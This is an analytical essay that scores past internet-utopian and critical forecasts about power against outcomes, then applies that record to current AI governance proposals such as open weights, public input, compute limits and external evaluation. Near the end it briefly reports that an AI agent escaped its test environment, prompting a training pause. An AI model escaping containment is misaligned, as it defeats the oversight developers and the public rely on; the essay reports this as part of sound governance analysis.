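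Morozov made one clearly wrong forecast about rulers. In 2009 he wrote that removing blog posts was "no longer a viable option", because a blogger's friends would spread whatever the censors deleted, and that governments would rely on propaganda instead. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, then all at Harvard, examined what the Chinese government did.

Researchers downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese sites and checked later which had disappeared. Censors had removed about 13 percent, mostly within a day. Deletions were concentrated among posts about events that might bring people into the streets, while much harsh criticism of the government stayed up.

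This pattern could have come from differences in who wrote which posts, so they ran an experiment, published in 2014. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 posts. Some were about real protests and similar events, and others were about news with no crowd involved. Each group included posts that supported the government and posts that criticized it. Censors were far more likely to remove the posts about protests, whether they supported or criticized the government. Criticism alone made no clear difference.

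They also set up their own social media site in China, using censorship software from a Chinese supplier. The supplier's support staff recommended two or three human censors for every 50,000 users.

In 2017 King, Pan and Roberts analyzed leaked emails from a local propaganda office and estimated that the Chinese government posts about 448 million comments a year under ordinary-looking names. Diamond and Morozov had both described armies of paid commentators, and Morozov expected them to smear dissidents. The commentators King, Pan and Roberts studied mostly avoided arguments and changed the subject, often by praising China, which fits better with Morozov's other forecast about distraction.

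The political scientists Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky later argued that much of the uncensored criticism in the first study came from periods when officials had asked the public to comment on a policy. If so, the censors were less tolerant than they seemed. They have since become stricter, especially about Xi Jinping.

Barlow had told governments that they could not enforce their will online, but the Chinese government has found that it can do so just by stopping people from acting together. Its control is not complete. In November 2022, after a fire in Ürümqi killed ten people, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns. Police tracked down participants using phone data, but within two weeks the government dropped most of its Covid rules.

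### Switching the network off

Shirky expected shutdowns to backfire, and some evidence suggests that they can. When Mubarak cut off Egypt's internet in January 2011, protests became more scattered and harder to police, and the political scientist Navid Hassanpour has argued that the blackout helped cause this. Bangladesh's government cut off internet access for almost the whole country during student protests in July 2024, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled three weeks later.

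Shirky was right that internet shutdowns hurt the economy, but he underestimated how much economic damage a frightened government will accept. The campaign group Access Now and its partners counted 283 shutdowns in 39 countries in 2023 and 296 in 54 countries in 2024. Ethiopia kept the region of Tigray largely offline for about two years during a civil war. Iran cut off internet access for nearly everyone for about a week in November 2019 while its forces killed hundreds of protesters, and did so again, for longer, during a far bloodier crackdown in January 2026.

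Governments can also lose support by leaving the internet on. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied the spread of fast mobile internet in 116 countries and found that as the service arrived, people's approval of their government fell, except where the state censored the internet. In *After Egypt* (2011), Lynch judged that the new media strengthened some abilities of authoritarian states and weakened others, and this was a good forecast. The claim that rulers would be unable to cope held only for some, mainly those who had not prepared. Tufekci made the point more bluntly, writing that "Power always learns" in an essay excerpted by the Social Science Research Council.

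### Five hundred studies and some newer experiments

In 2022, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 studies of digital media and democracy. Digital media use was associated with more political participation and more knowledge of the news, and these benefits were clearest in autocracies and young democracies. It was also associated with lower trust in institutions, more polarization and more support for populists, particularly in established democracies. Most of the studies measured only correlations, so they often can't separate the effects of social media from the habits of the people who use it.

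Experiments can test what social media causes, and they usually show smaller effects than observational studies do. Before the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta paid some of about 35,000 users to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Their views of the other party, trust in the election result and likelihood of voting hardly changed, and those who stayed off Facebook knew slightly less about the news.

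The kind of posts a site shows people may matter more. In an experiment on X during the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers for ten days. People who saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic rules felt about two degrees warmer towards that party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt about two degrees colder. These experiments lasted only weeks and took place in one rich democracy, so they provide little evidence about whether social media helps to topple a dictator.

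### Nepal, September 2025

Shirky had borrowed a theory from Ethan Zuckerman, then at Harvard, that explains why a general ban is risky. Most people won't notice if a state blocks a tool that only dissidents use, but blocking the site where everybody shares pictures of cute cats angers people who had no interest in politics.

On September 4, 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, because they had not registered under new rules. Nepal was a democracy, but many young people were out of work, and families relied on these apps to talk to the millions of citizens living abroad. Videos contrasting the luxuries of politicians' children with ordinary life were already spreading. On September 8 young people marched in Kathmandu and other cities, and the police killed 19 of them. The government lifted the ban that night. The next day crowds burned parliament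 and other public buildings, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. More than 70 people died in all.

The protesters then had to agree on someone to represent them, which Egypt's protesters had found very hard. Over 100,000 people had joined a server run by the youth group Hami Nepal on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. On September 10, after hours of debate, the server's members voted on who should lead an interim government. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice known for her rulings against corruption, won about half of the 7,713 votes, which could have come from anywhere in the world. Fewer than one in twelve members voted, even though it took only a click. Participation in online groups is usually lopsided like this.

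The poll had no legal force. The army, which by then controlled the streets, talked to the protesters' representatives, and the president appointed Karki prime minister on September 12 and dissolved parliament. Lawyers objected that the constitution required a prime minister to be a member of parliament, which she was not. The poll let the protesters propose a candidate before the politicians and generals could choose one, but it had influence only because the army and the president accepted the result. In Madagascar a few weeks later, young people who had also organized online drove out their president, and an army colonel took his place.

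Karki kept her promise to hold an election on March 5, 2026, and nearly 19 million people were eligible to vote. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded in 2022, won about two thirds of the seats. Balendra Shah, a 35-year-old rapper and former mayor of Kathmandu, became prime minister. The protests led to a peaceful change of government within seven months, through a party that already had candidates and local branches. It is too early to tell whether Nepal will be less corrupt or better governed, and in Tunisia the gains took ten years to unravel.

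## Which forecasts held, for advocates and for critics

Within days, the apps in Nepal had done what people expected of them, but the army, the president and finally the voters decided who would govern. The other cases followed much the same pattern.

In the table below, ICANN, Facebook and The DAO have separate rows because their votes ended differently. The DAO's row also covers later DAOs. Where advocates made several claims of one kind, the cell combines them, so one success and one failure count as "held in part".

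| Case | Capability | Adoption | Power | Institution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Cybersyn | Held in part | Failed | Failed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace | Held | Held in part | Failed | Held in part | Held in part |
| ICANN's election | Held | Held in part | Failed | Failed | Not tested |
| Facebook's votes | Held | Failed | Failed | Failed | Not tested |
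| The DAO and its successors | Held in part | Held in part | Held in part | Held in part | Not tested |
| Free software | Held | Held | Held in part | Held in part | Held in part |
| Wikipedia | Held | Held | Held in part | Held in part | Held |
| Web 2.0 | Held | Held in part | Held in part | Held in part | Held in part |
| Uprisings | Held | No separate claim | Held in part | Failed | Failed |

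Some of these verdicts could reasonably go the other way. Beer expected the government to discard its thick reports "eventually", but the coup left him less than two years, so that claim counts as untested. In the ICANN and Facebook rows, the end of voting is counted twice because it settled both who held power and whether the new institution would last. Commentators on the uprisings assumed that people had phones and accounts, so there is no adoption forecast to score.

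### Capability did best and power did worst

Seven of the nine capability forecasts held and two held in part. Of the nine power forecasts, five held in part and four failed. If "held" scores 1, "held in part" 0.5 and "failed" 0, capability forecasts average 0.89, adoption 0.50, institution 0.31 and power 0.28. Counting the three voting schemes as one case raises these averages slightly, to 0.90, 0.56, 0.36 and 0.31. The capability forecast did better than the power forecast in eight of the nine rows and tied with it in The DAO's row.

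The evidence that advocates forecast adoption well is weaker. Adoption forecasts did better than forecasts about power in four rows and tied in four, and much of their lead comes from free software and Wikipedia. Without those two, the adoption average drops to a third. Cohen's view that advocates foresaw capability and adoption well but structural change badly is therefore right about capability and only somewhat right about adoption.

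Advocates also had an easier task when forecasting what technology could do. Barlow was describing copying that people already did, and Raymond published his essay on the bazaar after Linux had shown that the method worked. Beer made a forecast about something nobody had built, and it came only half true. Claims about power tended to be absolute, which made them easier to disprove. The claim that governments have no means of enforcement is false as soon as one government finds some. Benkler, who hedged more than most, is in one of the best rows in the table.

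### How forecasters of technology usually do

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans who had no utopian program to promote with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. As with the utopian programs, predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not improve it.

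In 1967, the American futurist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published the best-known list of technology forecasts, naming one hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and counted it as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45 percent met that standard. The highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. The lowest-rated was human hibernation for months or years, followed by the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

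Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a far better score. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. They gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations even odds, give or take a factor of five, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. Muehlhauser infers that they considered each item on the main list more than 83 percent likely.

The accuracy of the forecasts varied greatly by field. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with no more than about half in any of the other eight fields. Albright attributes this to steady trends toward more capable and cheaper technology, which were already visible when the forecasts were made in 1967. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye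 et al., 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though its data could not explain why. Since forecasts in this field tend to do well, the cyber-utopians' good record on capability is no sign of special insight.

Computing has also exceeded some forecasts, though the usual complaint is that forecasts are too optimistic. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* points out that mobile phones succeeded beyond what even some of their promoters expected. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, makes a similar exception for electronics, but says that anyone who had projected the pace of 1966 forward in transport, materials or medicine would have expected far more than happened. He adds that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but that people did not want them, so the forecast was right about capability and wrong about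 adoption.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) uses a stricter test and reports lower scores. It allows an error of 30 percent of the forecast's length, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Of 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, about a third succeeded. By subject, demographic forecasts did best, at 41 percent, compared with 37 percent for technology and 18 percent for the economy. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend were right 48 percent of the time, against 16 percent for those based on expert opinion. Forecasts of more than twenty years did no worse than forecasts of ten. None of the study's categories covers politics or institutions, so it cannot show whether the low scores for forecasts about power are normal.

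The closest evidence on which forecasts hold comes from world politics. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) checked forecasts that experts and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at judging which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at judging whose borders would change. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, but the result suggests that some questions about states are predictable decades ahead, at least when change is slow and its causes are known. This may not apply to votes run by a company, which can end them quickly, whereas a nuclear program takes years and leaves traces.

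Tetlock and colleagues also discuss an error that matters for any promise that someone can withdraw: people tend to underestimate how quickly repeated risks add up. If an event has probability *f* in each period, and the periods are independent, its probability over *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. If a company has a 10 percent chance each year of abolishing its users' vote, the chance that it does so within ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. A voting scheme may therefore look safe in any one year and still be unlikely to last ten years.

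All these percentages depend on how strict the judge is. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80 percent of the predictions H. G. Wells published in 1901 were at least partly right. If partly right forecasts count, the nine power forecasts in the table score 56 percent. A deeper problem is that old forecasts seldom come with a baseline (Muehlhauser 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*). Nobody asked ordinary newspaper readers in 1996 whether governments could control the internet, so nobody knows whether they would have done better than Barlow.

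### The critics who foresaw concentration

Barbrook and Cameron, academics at the University of Westminster in London, wrote the best-known early attack on internet utopianism, *The Californian Ideology* (1995). It criticized the mixture of hippie ideals and free-market economics that they found in *Wired*. Barbrook recalled in an interview (Schneider 2023, *Polemic Becomes Canon*) that they wrote it while setting up a master's course and were too busy to do their own research in California.

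The publisher of *The Internet Revolution*, a reprint of "The Californian Ideology", says in its summary that the corporate takeover of the internet and the exposure of mass surveillance vindicated the essay. But Barbrook and Cameron mainly feared that poor people would not get online. They wrote that phone companies were already neglecting poor inner-city areas, and they expected a new "apartheid" between the information-rich and the information-poor. Access has since spread to most of the world, so this forecast held only in part. They were more accurate in arguing that governments, companies and amateurs had built computing together and would go on doing so, which describes Linux today well.

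Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, came closer to foreseeing concentrated ownership. In 1984, in *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, he mocked the idea that the personal computer would cure social ills. His 1997 essay on what he called cyberlibertarianism criticized a manifesto from a think tank allied with Newt Gingrich, the Republican speaker of the House. The manifesto promised that the people would own cyberspace, but it called for the government to let cable and phone companies work together instead of making them compete. According to the extracts that Fernhout (2010) reposted in *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism*, Winner pointed to the mergers of Disney with ABC and of Time Warner with Turner Broadcasting, and asked what had become of the predicted collapse of large, centralized structures. He warned of a society in which "a handful of organizations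 control all the major channels" for news, entertainment and opinion.

Winner correctly forecast that companies would hold power, but he had the wrong companies in mind. A regulator guided by his examples would have watched Disney and missed Google, then a search engine project by two Stanford students. Critics, like advocates, found it much easier to predict that someone would hold power than to predict who it would be.

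### The critic who thought nobody would come

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades and had tracked down a hacker, published "The Internet? Bah!" in *Newsweek* in February 1995, and a book, *Silicon Snake Oil*, the same year. The 1995 Blog's *'The Internet? Bah!'* (2015) lists his predictions. He scoffed at the idea that people would buy books and newspapers over the internet, and Amazon began selling books online within months. He also wrote that video on demand would remain a dream and that his telephone would not merge with his computer. He doubted online shopping because the network had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople, according to Elon University's archive. The lack of secure payment was a real obstacle in 1995, but engineers and banks had every reason to solve it.

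Stoll did better on politics. He dismissed electronic town meetings and wrote that "no computer network will change the way government works", as Elon University's archive records. That forecast partly held, since governments have published much more data but given up few decisions. Gizmodo's *The Internet? Bah!* quotes his remark "When most everyone shouts, few listen", which anticipated the findings on who gets read online.

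The critics who appear in earlier cases fit into the same scheme:

| Critic | Claim | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoll, 1995 | Video on demand will remain a dream | Capability | Failed |
| Stoll, 1995 | People will not buy books and newspapers online | Adoption | Failed |
| Barbrook and Cameron, 1995 | Lack of money will keep the poor offline | Adoption | Held in part |
| Goldman, 2005 | Wikipedia will fail within five years | Adoption | Failed |
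| Michels, 1911 | A few people will take over every large organization and put their own interests first | Power | Held in part |
| Stoll, 1995 | Big Brother will find it hard to trace people | Power | Failed |
| Easterbrook, 1996 | China must follow the international consensus to stay connected | Power | Failed |
| Winner, 1997 | A handful of organizations will control the main channels | Power | Held |
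| Goldsmith, 1998 | Governments will act through people and companies they can reach | Power | Held |
| Lessig, 1999 | Business and law together will make internet users easier to control | Power | Held |
| Morozov, 2009 | Rulers will spy and distract, because deleting posts no longer works | Power | Held in part |
| Stoll, 1995 | No network will change the way government works | Institution | Held in part |
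| Barbrook and Cameron, 1995 | States, companies and amateurs will all have a part in the network | Institution | Held |

The critics' nine claims about power and institutions average 0.61, against 0.29 for the advocates. The critics' four claims about capability and adoption average about 0.13, far below the advocates. The sample is small and biased, since people remember critics who were spectacularly right or, like Stoll, spectacularly wrong. Michels's law also predates all of the technologies, so he was not making a forecast about them.

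### Where the pessimists did no better

Stoll made the same mistake about surveillance as the utopians. He wrote that obscurity and the high cost of collecting information would continue to protect people's privacy. That cost then fell for the same reason that publishing became cheap. Easterbrook shared the optimists' belief that China could not both filter the network and stay on it.

The pessimists' dates were no better. Goldman gave Wikipedia five years and Moglen gave the Chinese Communist Party twenty-five, but both organizations outlasted those deadlines. Predicting that things will stay the same is no safer, since Wise found such predictions neither more nor less accurate than predictions of change.

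Critics had trouble when they made proposals of their own. Barbrook and Cameron admired Minitel, the French state's online network, which had attracted millions of users after 1981 by giving free terminals to people who gave up their paper phone book. They accepted that its technology was dated but thought it showed what a government could do. France closed it in 2012, and no European government built a successor that could compete with the internet. Barbrook told Schneider that a Europe-wide Minitel might have led to a different outcome, but that getting the national phone monopolies to work together would have been very difficult. Glushkov's network in the Soviet Union had met much the same obstacle.

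Vagueness can also make a forecast hard to check when it comes from a critic rather than an advocate. Barbrook and Cameron wrote that the "technologies of freedom are turning into the machines of dominance", but they named no mechanism that anyone could check. The programmer Dan Luu, who scored the records of famous futurists, found most of Alvin Toffler's predictions too vague to score. In the rest, Toffler, whose name is on the manifesto that Winner attacked, tended to declare a trend important just as it was about to stop.

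### Four explanations for the failures on power

One explanation is that when a technology makes something cheap, power moves to whoever controls what is still scarce. This fits Web 2.0 well. Publishing became almost free while attention stayed scarce, and the companies that direct attention became gatekeepers. It does not fit ICANN's election. The internet made a worldwide vote cheap to hold, but the board could end it because the bylaws gave it that power, which had nothing to do with scarcity. The explanation is also much easier to apply in hindsight than to use for forecasting. In 1994 Barlow used this reasoning to argue that timeliness and a distinctive voice would be valuable. Both did stay scarce, but most of the people who had them gained less than the services that controlled access to the audience.

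Another explanation is that few people take part, so those few make the decisions. DAOs are the clearest example. Egypt in 2011 is the counterexample, since huge crowds took part and the army still ended up in charge. Low turnout can also result from powerlessness, as it probably did at Facebook.

Governments can act through physical and commercial chokepoints such as cables, offices and bank accounts, as they did in the Yahoo case, China's filtering and the European fines. Barbrook and Cameron noted in 1995 that Singapore's government was organizing a fiber-optic network while trying to control what it carried. When China's government blocked foreign services, users had domestic ones to turn to. Nepal's government blocked apps that people used to talk to relatives abroad, and it lost power five days later. A chokepoint is therefore most useful to a government that can block a service without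 disrupting everyday life.

The last explanation is that someone has to pay for upkeep, and whoever pays gains influence. Linux fits this well, since companies now employ most of its developers. Barbrook made a similar point to Schneider about early online communities, which ran like collectives although "someone owns the collective". But Wikipedia's editors have twice forced the foundation that pays for their servers to back down. The internet itself fits less neatly. Barbrook and Cameron stress that it depended almost entirely on the American government for its first twenty years. Yet that government handed the network over to private companies and let a nonprofit coordinate its addresses.

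Each explanation covers only some rows of the table. They also overlap, since the company that pays for the servers usually controls what is scarce and gives a government someone to fine. The results for the power forecast line up with another feature, whether dissenters can copy the shared work and leave. They can in free software, Wikipedia and Ethereum, and the forecast held in part in all three. It failed in four of the other six cases. Three cases are too few to prove that the right to leave caused the better result, but it worked through an identifiable mechanism each time, most visibly when the Spanish Wikipedians left over advertising.

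### State projects and stateless movements

Beer's and Barlow's forecasts about power both failed, even though Beer needed a government to install his system and Barlow wanted governments to stay away. Dependence on the state therefore does not explain the failures, but it did affect who could take power. In Chile, the engineers and government-appointed managers already had power and kept it. On the internet, companies took control of much of what Barlow had expected users to govern, and governments then regulated the companies.

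Soldiers stopped Cybersyn, while ICANN and Facebook ended their own schemes. Free software, Wikipedia and Web 2.0 survived, but success made free software dependent on companies and the other two less open.

The two cases with the best adoption, free software and Wikipedia, did better on power than the two where adoption failed, Cybersyn and Facebook's votes, so the table does not support the idea that success spoils these programs. The coup does not explain everything that went wrong with Beer's plan, since democratic Uruguay finished a version of his system without giving workers any new power.

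## Current proposals for governing AI, judged against the record

The earlier programs' forecasts about power were most accurate where dissenters could copy the shared work and leave. Five current visions of AI contain similar forecasts, and one of these visions relies on the right to copy and leave.

### Open-weight models will spread power

In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, the trained parameters that let others run and alter the model. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why in a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He expected open models to overtake closed rivals, as Linux had, and wrote that openness would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies".

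Free software is clearly the closest past case to open AI models. As with Linux, anyone with the right machines can run a published model, retrain it on their own documents and keep using it whatever its developer does later. But the machines are expensive. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up 810 gigabytes, slightly more than ten of Nvidia's H100 chips can hold. Users can store the parameters less precisely or choose a smaller model, but control over the best open models goes mainly to organizations with servers and engineers, as it did with Linux.

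Open-weight models are harder to keep developing than open-source software. Programmers who fork Linux have its source code and can keep improving it. People who fork a model have the finished parameters but usually not the training data, and they would need a huge number of chips to train a successor. Their copy falls behind with each new release, so open weights spread power only while some developer keeps publishing them.

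Meta soon became more cautious. Its license already required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By late 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and were some months behind the strongest public models.

The American government can therefore slow the development of open-weight models by restricting chips, but no government can recall weights already published. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. Since November 19, advanced chips have needed an American license if they go into data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business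 Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad entirely.

Companies that keep their best models closed also say they want to spread power. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes the safer future as one "where power is broadly distributed". SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, worries about a handful of companies or people controlling AI. But customers use OpenAI's best models on its servers and on its terms, much as people use Facebook.

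### Public input will shape how models behave

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in asking the public what rules AI should follow. Its announcement, *Democratic Inputs to AI*, said that "no single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions" and that the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding".

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went further and trained a model on the public's answers. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Collective Constitutional AI*:

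1. About 1,000 American adults voted on statements about how an AI should behave and added statements of their own. They cast some 38,000 votes.
2. Software sorted the voters into groups with similar opinions and scored each statement by its support in every group.
3. The researchers turned the high-scoring statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for the model.
4. They trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own, and compared them.

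For each group, the software adds one to the number who agreed and divides the result by the number who voted plus two. It then multiplies the groups' results together to score the statement. Suppose two groups have 98 voters each. If 89 people in one group and 9 in the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If 49 people in each group agree with another statement, it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Both statements have 98 supporters, but the second scores higher because its support is spread evenly across the groups. The method therefore leaves out the most divisive questions, where it matters most who decides.

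The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The model trained on the public's version did as well as the other model on tests of language and math and showed less social bias. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company took only one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights.

The forecast about who will hold power is that the public will have a real say in the rules for AI. The closest past case is Facebook's user votes. In both the current proposals and Facebook's votes, the company framed the exercise and could ignore the result. The current proposals use a representative sample, so they don't need a minimum turnout like the one Facebook set.

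In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and adopted some of their suggestions. Anthropic's staff, with comments from outside experts, wrote the much longer constitution that the company published in January 2026. Legislatures make the rules that bind these companies. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and lets the state fine them for breaking those plans, but it does not require them to follow the public's wishes about how a model behaves.

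AI might also help people participate. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes work on software that fills in a voter's missing preferences or finds a delegate with similar views. This would answer Michels's complaint that members lack the time and knowledge to decide for themselves, but it would not have stopped ICANN's board from abolishing the elections.

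### AI can plan an economy

Fernández Salguero (2026) argues in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* that planning "cannot be dismissed merely by pointing to matrix size", in reply to the criticism sometimes made that no central planner could do the necessary calculations.

If a unit of steel takes half a unit of electricity to make, and a unit of electricity takes a fifth of a unit of steel, the economy has to make 100 units of steel to deliver 90 to final users, because producing the 50 units of electricity uses up the other 10. For any number of sectors, the answer is x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where d lists what final users want, A lists what each sector needs from the others per unit of output, and x is what each sector must produce. The program did this calculation for 2,600 sectors in about eight thousandths of a second.

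In the main test, a planner that uses this formula competes with two simulated markets in artificial economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner's demand data has an average error of about 3 percent, and the planner sets aside reserves for essential goods. In the markets, firms respond to prices over ten rounds, and one market also hedges more against shortages. A separate part of the program then adds up eleven kinds of harm, including shortages, inequality, corruption and violations of rights, using 25 sets of weights.

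| Average harm (lower is better) | Planner | Market | Market with more hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| 5 new economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 further economies | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner outperformed the markets in every economy tested. In a simulated fuel crisis, it left 8 percent of essential demand unmet, while the two markets left 78 and 67 percent unmet. A search for conditions under which the markets would do better found none, but the search ran for only 18 steps in each of five kinds of economy.

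Fernández Salguero then explains why this is not evidence that planning works better. The program assigns firms to sectors at random, so a sector's chance of getting no firm is (149/150)¹⁴⁰, or about 39 percent. In a typical economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, and no new firm could enter them. The planner supplies every sector and tries to meet at least 94 percent of essential demand, and the scoring rewards meeting that demand. The test does not model the invention of new products.

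The code sets the planner's violations of rights to zero in every run, which implicitly predicts that the planner will not abuse its power. Even the search for the planner's weaknesses could not have found an abuse. Beer similarly assumed that officials would follow the rule about who saw a warning first, and they did not. Fernández Salguero recommends letting violations arise from the planner's decisions, such as how much to spy on people or how to ration goods.

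Cybersyn is the obvious past comparison, though it never planned production in this sense. Computing power was scarce in Chile, whereas any laptop could now do the calculations. Collecting honest figures is still hard, and the simulation assumes that every figure arrives. It includes firms that exaggerate their needs, but it catches them with an audit that nobody can corrupt. Someone must also choose the plan's goal, and Pournaras and colleagues point out that there is no established science for deciding which goal a society should optimize.

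### Developers will limit themselves

OpenAI's leaders have asked for limits before. In May 2023 Altman, in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, called it "essential to develop regulations that incentivize AI safety". According to The Decoder, he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever also published ideas that month for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They suggested that the leading developers could agree to cap how fast AI capability grows each year, with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. By late 2026 neither the cap nor the inspectorate existed.

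On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman tried again in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers could raise as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Their forecast about power is that companies competing to build superintelligence can restrain themselves and one another.

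A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested log-perplexity, also called loss, as a yardstick. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a language model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next in a text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

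One problem with a common limit on loss per token is that companies divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 9 on the same passage, which one company splits into 12 tokens and the other into 15. Their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60, so a limit that barred losses below 0.68 would restrict the second company but not the first. Measuring the loss per character on the same text would fix this.

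A harder problem is that loss does not reflect all of a model's training. On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss figures in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to work on shared measures. But loss describes a model only after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and is unaffected by reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Kaplan objects that loss therefore misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If it did, the limit would not restrain developers for long, because they could reach the same capabilities another way.

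Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not set the first limit, say who would check compliance, or specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, because OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from its test environment. OpenAI says it did so "at a real competitive cost", though it chose when to stop and when to start again.

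The closest past case to AI developers' promises to observe safety limits is ICANN's promise of elected seats, because in both cases the promise bound only the people who could change it. But no other organization lost anything when ICANN ended the elections, whereas a developer that breaks a safety limit may endanger its rivals and get ahead of them, so they have a strong reason to catch it.

They would need to see inside one another's companies to do that. Anthropic let the research organization METR assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers, which is a reasonable concern,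 but the removal leaves rivals and the public with little to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. That would be an improvement if the evaluators can publish what they find and Anthropic cannot easily dismiss the evaluators.

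In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still only a proposal, but since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The EU's approach has the better record, since Goldsmith's forecast that governments would act through companies they can reach was one of the few forecasts about power that proved correct. The Act may have a gap, because some lawyers think its research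 exemption covers tests inside the companies.

### Abundance will follow

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* after Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem about a "cybernetic ecology". He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He also expected systems that could work out new insights to arrive in 2026, and they did.

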